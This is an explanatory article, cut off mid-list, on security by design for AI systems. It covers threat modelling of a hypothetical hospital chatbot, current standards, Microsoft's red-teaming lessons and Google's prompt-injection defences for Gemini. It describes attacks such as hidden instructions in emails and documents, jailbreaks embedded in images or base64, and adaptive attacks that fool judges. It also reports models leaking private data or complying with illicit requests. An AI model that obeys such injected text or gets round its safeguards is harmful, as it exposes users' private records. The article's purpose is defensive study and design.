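# Security by Design for AI Systems: Threat Modelling, Red Teaming, Tiered Controls and Access to Training Data

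## What threat modelling, red teaming and security by design mean for AI

Security by design means deciding how a system will resist attack while its architecture can still change, and building in the protection from the start. Software engineers have had this advice for decades. For artificial intelligence, the practice relies on two methods. Threat modelling produces a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how they could reach it, and what the designers assume to be safe. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses. A team can make a threat model before any code exists, since it needs only a whiteboard and some people who know the system, but red teaming can't start until there is something to attack.

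AI needs some separate treatment because a trained model follows rules it learned from data rather than rules someone wrote. Anyone who can change the data can therefore change the model's behaviour, and anyone who can query the model may learn something about the data. Repairs are also expensive, because fixing a badly chosen training set often means retraining the model. NCSC and CISA, the British and American cyber security agencies, argued in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) that security by design costs a good deal throughout a system's life but prevents costlier redesigns later.

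### The assets and the attackers

An AI system has more kinds of assets to protect than most software does. They include the training data, from which the model learns, and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without permission, and RAND, an American research institute, grades their protection on a scale of five security levels. The assets also include ordinary code, prompts (including the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and tools, which are other programs that the model can call to search a database or send a message. Outputs need protection too, because they can leak secrets and because people act on them. NCSC and CISA add some assets that are easy to overlook, namely user feedback, logs and the team's own assessments of where the model fails,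 such as red-team reports, which can show an attacker the model's weaknesses.

Different assets attract different attackers. A criminal gang wants records that it can sell or hold to ransom, while a competitor or a foreign intelligence service may want the weights. A bored employee wants to look up a neighbour, and some users only want the model to do something that its operator forbids. Other attackers never log in. They use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the model will later read and then follow against its user's interest. Designers have to specify which of these attackers they are defending against, because access logs will deter the bored employee but do very little to stop an intelligence service, and a clinic could not afford the defences that would.

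### Threat modelling, with a hospital chatbot as the example

A hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot for its patient website. Patients will ask it how to prepare for a scan, what a discharge letter means, or when their next appointment is. The project team plans to fine-tune an existing language model (train it a little further) on ten years of letters from the hospital's doctors to their patients, so that it learns the local procedures and a kind tone. The chatbot will also look up the logged-in user's record, read documents that patients upload, and book appointments.

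The team begins by drawing where the data goes. Staff copy letters from the records system to a training machine, training on them changes the model's weights, and the new weights move to the live server. A patient's question travels from a browser to the web application and then to the model, which calls the record service. The answer goes back to the patient, and a copy of the whole exchange goes into a log. Drawings like this tend to expose a flow that nobody had mentioned. In this case it was the log, with which the hospital was about to create a second store of medical conversations outside the records system and its careful permissions.

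Next the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. One lies between the patient's browser and the hospital's server. Another surrounds the base model, which comes from an outside supplier. NCSC and CISA advise treating imported weights as untrusted code, because loading them can let an attacker run commands. An uploaded document also crosses a boundary when the model reads it.

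The boundary between the training machine and the live server is the one a team could most easily leave off the drawing. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires that training data from non-public sources stay inside the training and development environments. The hospital's plan seems to comply, since no letter ever goes to the live server. But the model's weights do go there, along with any sentences the model has memorised from the letters.

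With the drawing done, the team lists threats. A blank page mostly yields whatever was in last week's news, so people use a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its six letters stand for six classes of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program.
- Tampering: altering data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise.
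- Information disclosure: exposing data to someone with no right to it.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that nobody granted.

The team goes through the boxes and arrows of the drawing and asks which of the six could happen at each.

STRIDE dates from a time when programs kept instructions and data fairly separate, and it fits AI imperfectly. Poisoned training data is clearly tampering, but the damage shows up months later in a different component. A language model reads instructions and data in one stream of text, so the text of a letter can act as a command, and STRIDE has no category for that. ETSI therefore wants threat models to cover attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker works out sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers.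 In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Even that is serious for the hospital, because if the letters came from the cancer clinic, confirming that a patient's record was included would reveal the diagnosis.

A fuller catalogue of such attacks is ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains on the pattern of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks in general. ATLAS lists tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage), the techniques that serve them, mitigations, and case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the version of September 2025. By November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that cites MITRE's changelog, the figures had reached 16, 84 and 42. Some of that growth may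 be backlog and not new attacks, but either way a threat model from the summer lacked entries by the winter. The consultants behind Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) suggest using the catalogue in threat modelling because teams without a shared vocabulary overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". (A catalogue of 84 techniques can become a checkbox exercise too.)

The next step is to rank the threats. Most teams roughly rate each threat's likelihood and impact, and start with those that score high on both. The impact ratings are usually defensible, since a hospital, for example, knows how a leaked letter affects a patient. The likelihood ratings are closer to guesswork, because few organisations have any record of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS helps a little by labelling techniques according to the evidence behind them. "Feasible", for instance, marks a technique that has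 worked in a research setting. For the imaginary hospital, the ranking might look like this.

| Threat | STRIDE class | Likelihood | Impact | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone coaxes passages of old letters out of the model | Information disclosure | Medium | High | Do not train on the letters |
| A patient talks the chatbot into opening another patient's record | Elevation of privilege | High | High | The record service checks the login itself and returns only that patient's file |
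| Hidden instructions in an uploaded document steer the chatbot's tools | Elevation of privilege | Medium | High | No tool sends messages or edits records; the patient confirms each booking on a separate screen |
| An insider plants wrong dosing advice in the training text | Tampering | Low | High | Two people approve every change; doses come from the pharmacy's database |
| A relative logs in with a patient's password | Spoofing | High | Medium | A second login step before the chatbot shows anything from a record |
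| A patient and the hospital disagree about what the chatbot advised | Repudiation | Medium | Medium | A log that staff cannot alter |
| Automated questions flood the service | Denial of service | Medium | Low | A limit on questions per user; the telephone line stays open |

The top row changes the project most. Its "medium" rating averages over very different attackers. In a draft outline of security controls for AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats a finding from its own survey of attacks: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". NIST (2026) applies this to a model's training data. A stranger typing at random will probably get nothing. A former husband who knows the clinic, the month and the doctor's usual opening line is in a much better position, and he is also the person the patient would most want to keep from seeing the letter.

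The hospital could train the model on the letters and teach it not to reveal them, but it would then be relying on the model to behave as taught. A sounder principle is least privilege, which means giving each person, program or model only the access its task requires. The hospital can set permissions on a row in a database, but it has no comparable way to set them on part of a model's weights, and everyone who queries the model queries all of it. The hospital therefore has to restrict the data before training. It wanted the letters for their tone and procedures. Instead, staff can write a few hundred letters to invented patients, and the chatbot can retrieve the hospital's leaflets when a question calls for them. This takes staff time and probably makes the chatbot stiffer.

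There are intermediate choices. Staff could strip names and dates from the letters, which lowers the risk without removing it, because a rare disease and a small village identify a person well enough. Or the team could train with differential privacy, a technique with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible resulting models,

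P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

With a small ε, the finished model comes out almost the same whether or not a given letter was in the training data, so it can reveal little about that letter. This guarantee covers only one record. If each record is a letter and a patient has twelve of them, the guarantee for the patient weakens to 12ε. NCSC and CISA mention privacy-enhancing techniques among the considerations in choosing a model, and the fuller text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) warns that such theoretical guarantees can be difficult or expensive. For a chatbot that explains how to fast before a scan, leaving the letters out is simpler.

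Least privilege also resolves the case in the second row, because it means the model should never have access to all the records and decide who may see which. ETSI requires an AI system's permissions on other systems to be limited to what its function needs. NIST proposes separate, unshared identities for the training pipeline, the live service and the monitoring programs, each confined to its own datasets and machines. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions the system doesn't need, such as image input in a system that only uses text.

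No single control can be trusted completely, so designers use defence in depth, which means adding several independent controls so that the failure of one does not expose the asset. Three controls that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent. If one administrator's password opens all three, or if all three rely on the same model to judge whether a request looks suspicious, the chance that they all fail together rises to nearly one in ten. In the hospital, a check inside the record service and a limit on what the chatbot's tools can do are reasonably independent, whereas two paragraphs of instructions in the system prompt are not.

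Controls can also conflict. Under the repudiation row, the hospital has to keep a faithful log, but the log also holds medical secrets, as the drawing shows. The team will have to pick a retention period, limit who can read the log and accept the compromise.

That compromise goes into the last part of the threat model, which records what could still go wrong, who accepted that risk, and what would prompt a new review. ETSI states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after the controls are in place. Its standard requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. It also requires another review whenever a new setting or option brings new risks. If the hospital later lets the chatbot renew prescriptions, it will need to update the table above.

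### What a red team adds

Every threat model contains assumptions, and a red team tests them. The hospital's drawing shows patients as the only outsiders who supply text to the chatbot. Suppose the testers pose as an outside clinic and post a referral letter, which a clerk files in a patient's record and the chatbot later reads. The testers have found a route for outside text that the drawing omits. The hospital should respond by changing the design, for example by withdrawing the booking tool whenever a conversation includes text from outside the hospital, rather than by blocking the particular wording the testers used.

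Red teaming also depends on threat modelling. Without a threat model, testers can produce a long list of embarrassing outputs but have no way to tell which ones matter, and some critics hold that AI red teams neglect threat modelling in this way. A clean result means only that a particular group of testers found nothing with the access and time they had.

The official advice is weak on timing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre text puts threat modelling in the design stage but mentions red teaming only as a step before release, when the hospital has already paid for the fine-tuning. Some tests can come much earlier. The team could write fifty letters to invented patients, each with a distinctive phrase, fine-tune a trial model on them and ask the testers to extract the phrases. This would replace the guess in the table's top row with something closer to a measurement, at no risk to any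 patient, though the model could still retain a phrase that the testers failed to extract. Some of this work can be automated. MITRE (2026) describes software for rehearsing attacks from the ATLAS catalogue, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

Test results also depend on whether testers attack the model or the whole system. Testing a model means sending it inputs and judging its outputs. Testing a system also covers the login page, the record service, the tools, the logs, and the clerk who files the post. The hospital's model might refuse every request for another patient's file while the record service returns any file to anyone who bypasses the chatbot and types in a number. Or the model might try to follow a hidden instruction to email a letter to a stranger, but be unable to send it because the designers gave it no email tool. A poor score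 on the model is therefore a reason to examine the surrounding system closely, and even a good score is weak evidence that the system is safe.

ETSI therefore requires security testing of the models, applications and systems that developers release, and recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI. Commercial assessments are also starting to cover finished products, though not always their security. The British Standards Institution announced a scheme on 14 October 2026 that tests a whole language-model application, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists measures such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but a chatbot could do well on all of them and still leak records.

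### Four reasons to restrict training data

The hospital left the letters out of the training data for the patients' sake. Designers also restrict training data for other reasons, and the reasons are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

Confidentiality protects whoever holds the data, while privacy protects the people the data describe. A company's source code or a hospital's contract prices lose value once outsiders can read them, so the remedy is to restrict access through encryption, access lists and separate environments. Privacy can suffer even when every reader is authorised. A doctor may be entitled to open a patient's letter about a miscarriage, but the patient did not agree to its use in training a chatbot. The remedies for privacy are obtaining consent, collecting less data, removing identities, or leaving the data out. ETSI requires the data custodian,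 the party that controls permissions and data integrity, to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

Integrity depends on who can change data, not who can read it. A public leaflet on drug doses contains no secrets, but the hospital should care a great deal about who can edit the copy used for training. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its remedy therefore relies partly on provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. The standard requires developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends, but does not require, that the record include at least the source and the date and time, so that developers can check whether they used a web page that is later reported as poisoned.

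The fourth reason is that data can teach a model dangerous abilities. A developer might exclude laboratory results that link changes in a virus to how well it spreads, because a model trained on them could help somebody make a more dangerous virus. This concern can apply even if the results are accurate, name no patient and belong to no company. The threat comes from an ordinary user of the finished model, who does not need to steal or tamper with anything. Anonymising the data or checking its provenance does not help, since accurate data teaches the ability better. The hospital's letters do not raise this concern, but its virology laboratory might hold data that does.

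Official guidance covers the other three much more fully. The controls NIST is considering for its first AI volume include protection of stored information, provenance, consent, and keeping personal data in training to a minimum. None addresses dangerous abilities. This is not very surprising, since the volume's worked examples are machine maintenance and the screening of job applicants, and NIST describes the list as incomplete.

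### From the 2023 guidelines to the current standards

The guidelines of November 2023 are no longer current, but later documents are based on them. British and American agencies issued the guidelines with agencies from sixteen other countries, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed. They cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. They are recommendations, and they rely on phrases like "appropriate controls", so a hospital, for example, has to work out for itself which controls are appropriate.

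ETSI turned this sort of advice into requirements. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the 2023 guidelines and a British government code of practice. A first version, TS 104 223, appeared in April 2025. Its 13 principles expand to 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December 2025 as version 2.1.1, which still appears to be current in late 2026. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicts.

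The standard adds a stage for the end of a system's life and separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do. Organisations "shall" keep private training data out of the live environment, but they only "should" check that users cannot reconstruct that data from the model's answers, although this check may be more important for the hospital. Systems that academics build purely for research fall outside the scope. In June 2026 ETSI added TS 104 033, a specification for the machines that AI runs on. It covers matters such as isolating customers who share the same AI chips, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

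NIST is instead adapting SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that American agencies already use. It is doing this through an overlay, which is a selection of controls from the catalogue with guidance for one kind of situation. The January 2026 outline assumes that an organisation already runs the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, and sets out what to add for AI. The standard set already includes least privilege, and the overlay would add threat modelling by developers and the specific control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

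NIST planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. The project had been renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2026) after an executive order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The new term also covers programs such as those that sort job applications. The volume on generative AI, which a hospital with a chatbot would need, is planned for release third.

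## Microsoft's red-team exercises on more than 100 AI products

ETSI's standard requires developers to test their systems but does not record what testers find. Microsoft has published a selective record of its own findings. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the AI red team that Microsoft set up in 2018, draws on more than 80 operations and covers the period from 2021 to October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models on their own, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's word for assistants built into other software.

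### How the team chooses and describes an attack

The team starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. It narrows what to test by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A large model may follow malicious instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into an apparently random string of characters. A small model may not be able to read base64, so testing it for that weakness would waste time. A model that helps with short stories can also do much less damage than the same model summarising patient records.

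When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family of models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. This makes them more helpful, but it may also make them easier to jailbreak, or get to break their safety rules.

The team describes each attack under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness exploited, and the impact. It maps the methods to MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues whenever it can. The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. In one operation, the testers played people in distress who turned to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, and they note that most safety research assumes an attacker.

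### What the team learned

Microsoft's red team found that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks, the subject of much academic work, use a model's internal mathematics to calculate an input that forces a chosen output. They take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The most effective attacks also tended to combine weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, the testers combined two kinds of prompt injection with an application's ability to run code to extract private user data, a final step that a test of the model alone would have missed.

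The most useful lesson for designers is to assume that a model given untrusted input could produce any output, and could reveal any private information in that input. Better training makes these failures less likely but does not rule them out, so protection has to come largely from the system around the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect the work of securing AI systems ever to be finished. They aim to make attacks cost more than attackers would gain, and in early 2025 they judged that jailbreaking most models still cost little. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of questions about known harms. Red teams can look for new harms, but this requires people. The team found that a language model could judge whether an answer contained hate speech but was less reliable on medicine, cyber security or weapons, so the team had to call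 in specialists for those subjects.

### A flaw in ordinary software and a flaw in a model

One operation targeted an application that used generative AI to process videos. The testers scanned the services behind it and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling video files. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to internal machines that the outsider can't contact directly. An attacker could trigger this flaw, which did not depend on AI, with a malicious video file and potentially gain higher privileges inside the system.

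The product's developers removed a known flaw by updating FFmpeg, and they moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation, an architectural change, also limits the damage from flaws in FFmpeg that nobody has found yet. Converting a video doesn't normally require contact with internal machines, so a designer who applied least privilege could have isolated FFmpeg before anyone knew about the flaw.

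The second case is specific to AI and involves a vision language model, which takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for content that could help with illegal activities, but it often complied when they put the instructions in the picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training. The model had apparently learned to refuse such requests only when they were typed.

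The paper does not report whether a fix followed, which model was tested, or how many attempts "usually" and "often" are based on. Developers could have trained the model on more pictures of this kind, or extracted the text from each picture and put it through the same filter as typed text. In a product with no use for pictures, they could have switched off image input, as ETSI's rule on unneeded functions would suggest. More training would have made the model less likely to comply, but only removing image input would have made the attack impossible.

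### What such a record can show

The paper is good evidence that certain kinds of failure are possible, since one successful attack is enough to show this. For example, an AI product can fail through a video-processing library unrelated to its model.

The paper does not show how common such failures are. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many flaws they found or in how many products they found none, and the 100 products are not a random sample. Their chart of how many operations each year looked for security problems and how many looked for harmful content shows only what the team tested for.

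The paper also doesn't show whether the products became safer. Of the five case studies, only the one on the video application reports a fix. Three of the others, on automated scams, the chatbot's handling of distressed users, and gender stereotypes in generated pictures, describe only the problem. This may be because Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams develop the mitigations. The paper mentions "break-fix" cycles for Phi-3, in which testers and developers took turns over several rounds, but it gives no before-and-after results.

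Published attack success rates, the usual measure in this field, might not have settled the matter either. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who also work at Microsoft, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on rates that are not comparable. Suppose, for example, that a prompt breaks a model on 2% of attempts. A team that tries each prompt once will report a rate of about 2%. A team that tries each prompt 50 times and counts it as successful if any attempt works will report 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, for the same model and the same prompt.

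### The criticism of AI red teaming

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that red teaming has become narrower. In the armed forces, it meant challenging a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. AI companies, they argue, mostly look for flaws in individual models after building them. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, add that AI red teams rarely imitate a realistic attacker. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software, and none of the conventional papers reported attacking an AI component.

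Those are counts of published papers, and company teams publish little of what they do. Microsoft's operation on the video application included scanning and an attack on ordinary software, and three quarters of the products its team tested were more than a bare model. The criticism of looking only at models therefore isn't quite accurate for Microsoft's team, though it does apply to the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose to publish, because they locate the weakness in the model itself in four of the five.

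The complaint about attackers is harder to answer. Sinha and colleagues want testers to specify an attacker's goals, resources and habits, using intelligence about real groups. Microsoft's scheme has a heading for the actor, but its entries are as vague as "adversarial user" and do not include how much time this person has or what else they could try. Sinha and colleagues also report the criticism that jailbreak research ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search. Microsoft's picture case has this gap, because it lists the impact as the generation of illegal content without showing how much that content would have helped anyone.

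Microsoft calls red teaming the first step in identifying harms, before measuring and managing them, but it can still come after the main design decisions. The published cases all involve systems that already ran. Microsoft tries to pass on what it learns to the designers of later systems. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a list of ways in which agents (models that can take actions) fail, for engineers to use while designing agents.

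### Red teaming at the design stage

Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it asks how someone could corrupt or intercept the data flows, how the components might interact unexpectedly, and whether the architecture includes monitoring and controls from the start. Because there is no system to attack yet, this is closer to threat modelling than to testing, but it adds reviewers who did not create the design and whose job is to challenge it.

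A design review would have helped with only part of each of Microsoft's two cases. A reviewer looking at a diagram of the video application could have asked why the converter needed a network connection, and the answer would have led to isolating it. The review could not have caught the converter's outdated version, because software goes out of date later, during maintenance. For the vision model, a reviewer could have noticed that images were a second route for instructions, but finding out how often the model followed them would have required running it.

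Sinha and colleagues focus on the agreement between testers and the host organisation. The two sides would settle the scope, threat model, rules of engagement and reporting format before testing starts, and the host would legally protect testers who act in good faith. Sinha and colleagues also want organisations to test their secure-by-design assumptions earlier in development and to prefer designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model.

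These are sensible proposals, but neither paper tests them. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from conventional cyber security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. They also expect that coordinating so many people will be difficult. A small company would probably have to choose two or three of the seven stages.

### From a finding to a design decision

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is performative unless an organisation tracks, ranks and mitigates the problems it finds, and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. In practice, a finding has to go through five steps before it changes an architecture.

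**Severity.** Someone has to judge how serious the finding is. This is fairly easy for a flaw like the one in FFmpeg, because testers can reproduce and explain it. For harmful output, Bullwinkel and colleagues list three unknowns: how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked, and whether people would agree that the result is harmful. Severity also depends on the deployment. The picture jailbreak would be a minor problem in a tool that describes holiday photographs, but a serious one in an agent that can act on what it reads.

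The finding then needs an owner who can change the design. Sinha and colleagues say the red team should demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for its importance, while the host works with the testers on a fix. An owner who controls only the system prompt will probably fix the problem there, so a finding about network access should go to whoever controls the network.

The owner can fix a problem by blocking the particular attack, repairing the weakness behind it, or removing the access that made it dangerous. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known repair, so owners have to rely on defence in depth and restricted access. They suggest recording such a weakness as a class with many instances, so that nobody treats it as fixed after blocking one prompt.

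After a fix, repeating the attack on ordinary software usually shows whether the fix worked. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the fix worked. If an attack still works on a share p of attempts, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and it takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker never changes the wording.

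**Updated threat model.** The last step is to add the new attack route to the threat model diagram and look for it elsewhere. Microsoft did something similar with its list of ways AI agents fail. The first version drew largely on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and early experience, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it after a year of red teaming. Companies also need to share findings with each other. Sinha and colleagues recall that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from a model and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

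Google's account of this process is more explicit than Microsoft's. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes a loop between several teams. A threat intelligence team studies real attackers and passes their methods to the red team, which tries them on Google's systems. A vulnerability management team turns the red team's findings into automatic tests, and a detection and response team learns what it failed to notice. All the teams help fix the problems, and the findings inform the design of later products. Routine scans should catch known flaws, such as an outdated copy of FFmpeg, which leaves the red team free to look for unfamiliar ones.

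To get round the retesting problem, Grzelak and colleagues also recommend putting a conventional filter around the model, limiting an agent to a short list of tools, and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach. Developers can test a conventional filter separately and get the same result every time, but they still need to test the whole product. Grzelak and colleagues claim that these end-to-end tests provide "verifiable evidence" that old threats remain fixed, which seems too strong given what they say elsewhere about how unpredictable models are. Their paper describes its process more fully than Microsoft's, which mainly presents cases, but it gives no figures on how well the process works.

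### What automation adds and misses

Retesting 59 attempts by hand is tedious, but a program can do it easily. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the answers. Microsoft has since built it into a testing service for organisations that are putting agents into production (Microsoft, 2025). Such tools typically involve three models. One writes the attacks, the target answers them, and a third judges whether the answers broke the rules. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) observes that older models often make better attackers, because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful prompts. It recommends that the judge be as capable as possible.

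Automation increases the scale, coverage and repetition of testing. In one Chinese-language test set in the review, it expanded the material from 540 harmful requests to 10,800 attack prompts. Programs can also continue a conversation and refine the attack after each refusal, which exposes failures that single questions miss. The review cites work in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time, although the reported success rates of fixed attacks against the same defences were near zero.

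A low attack success rate may mean only that the judge is poor. In one experiment that the review describes, modest changes to the style of an answer increased the share of harmful content that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. At the extreme, deliberate manipulation led a judge to pass every harmful answer as safe. Srivastava and colleagues also find that tests and safety filters favour English, that many evaluations follow benchmarks more closely than realistic threats, and that few methods deal well with agents, whose failures can develop over many steps or lie dormant in memory.

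The review has problems. All three authors work at Infosys, an Indian technology company, and they searched only for open-access papers in English. They did not search the preprint server arXiv, though they cite more than two dozen preprints from it. One of their search strings matches any computing paper whose abstract contains the word "automated", so their chart of growing publications reveals little about red teaming. They claim that automation consistently finds flaws that manual testing cannot find, but they give no pooled comparison of the two. The evidence on fragile judges and adaptive attackers is stronger because it comes from specific experiments.

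Srivastava and colleagues recommend automated tools for most testing and people for complex or unfamiliar attacks. That seems reasonable for the chatbot's text box, where the hospital could run thousands of prompts overnight. Automated tools would not have found the referral letter that arrives by post, because somebody first had to notice that route.

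## Redesigning an email assistant so that hidden instructions cannot control it

In the hospital example, outside text reached the chatbot only after a clerk had filed a letter. With an email assistant, anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model without a person handling it first, and the assistant has to read that text to do its job.

Suppose the assistant can read email, open files and send messages. A stranger sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to forward her private messages to an outside address. Later she asks the assistant to summarize the day's email. If the model follows the stranger's instruction as well as hers, the stranger receives her messages without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

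This attack is called prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it reads the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text). Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to give that part less authority, but training does not guarantee that the model will respect the markers. The assistant also cannot ignore every request in an email, because some requests are part of its work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists replying with the information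 a sender wants among such an assistant's ordinary jobs.

### Training the model to resist

Google DeepMind tried to make its Gemini models better at telling the two apart. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, assume an attacker who can send the user an email or a calendar invitation but can't change what the user asks. The attacker wants a secret, such as a passport number, and has to write one message that works without knowing the secret or the conversation around it. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

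E[A(M(u, d, x), d)],

where u is the user's request, d is the private data and M is the model. A equals 1 if the model makes the tool call that leaks d, and 0 otherwise. The average runs over all the requests and secrets that the attacker might meet. The attacker can also query the model many times while preparing the message.

The team wrote thousands of invented conversations containing passport numbers, social security numbers or password reset codes. They ran three automated attack methods against an undefended Gemini 2.0. In every scenario, at least one method produced a message that worked on more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to make.

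They then tried eight defences, some that changed the prompt and others meant to detect the attack. They tested each defence against messages prepared for the undefended model and against adaptive attacks, which the software had refined against that defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the original messages. One of the best defences was a plain warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved email. Advice about prompt injection placed before the email helped much less. However, the warning could also block legitimate requests, such as a user asking the assistant to send her passport number to a travel agent.

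For Gemini 2.5, Google added training on successful attacks, each paired with a response that carried out only the user's request. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best adaptive attack obtained a passport number.

| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary sentences) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
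| Actor-Critic (ordinary sentences) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates falls from about 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated attacks that use random tokens, but it helped much less against attacks written in ordinary sentences, especially with the calendar tool, which Google had kept out of the training data. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the 94.6% rate is more relevant to the calendar tool than any average.

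The result would have looked far better without the adaptive tests. On a separate set of 1,799 prompts prepared against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on these figures alone would have misled them. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the success rate of the strongest calendar attack to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. At that rate of 6.2%, a message sent to 1,000 users like those in the test would still obtain about 62 passport numbers.

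These tests cover the model alone, without the further safeguards in Google's products. However, the same attack methods supplied both the training examples and the tests, which may make the training look more effective than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a similar weakness in published defences generally, as stronger, adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Shi and colleagues conclude that training is necessary but insufficient, and recommend combining it with protection outside the model.

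### CaMeL: separating the planner from the reader

One such protection is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as Microsoft's red team advises. The starting point was an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. CaMeL adds labels and checks to this split. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a proposed extension, describe how the parts fit together:

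1. A planner, which is a language model, receives the user's request but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
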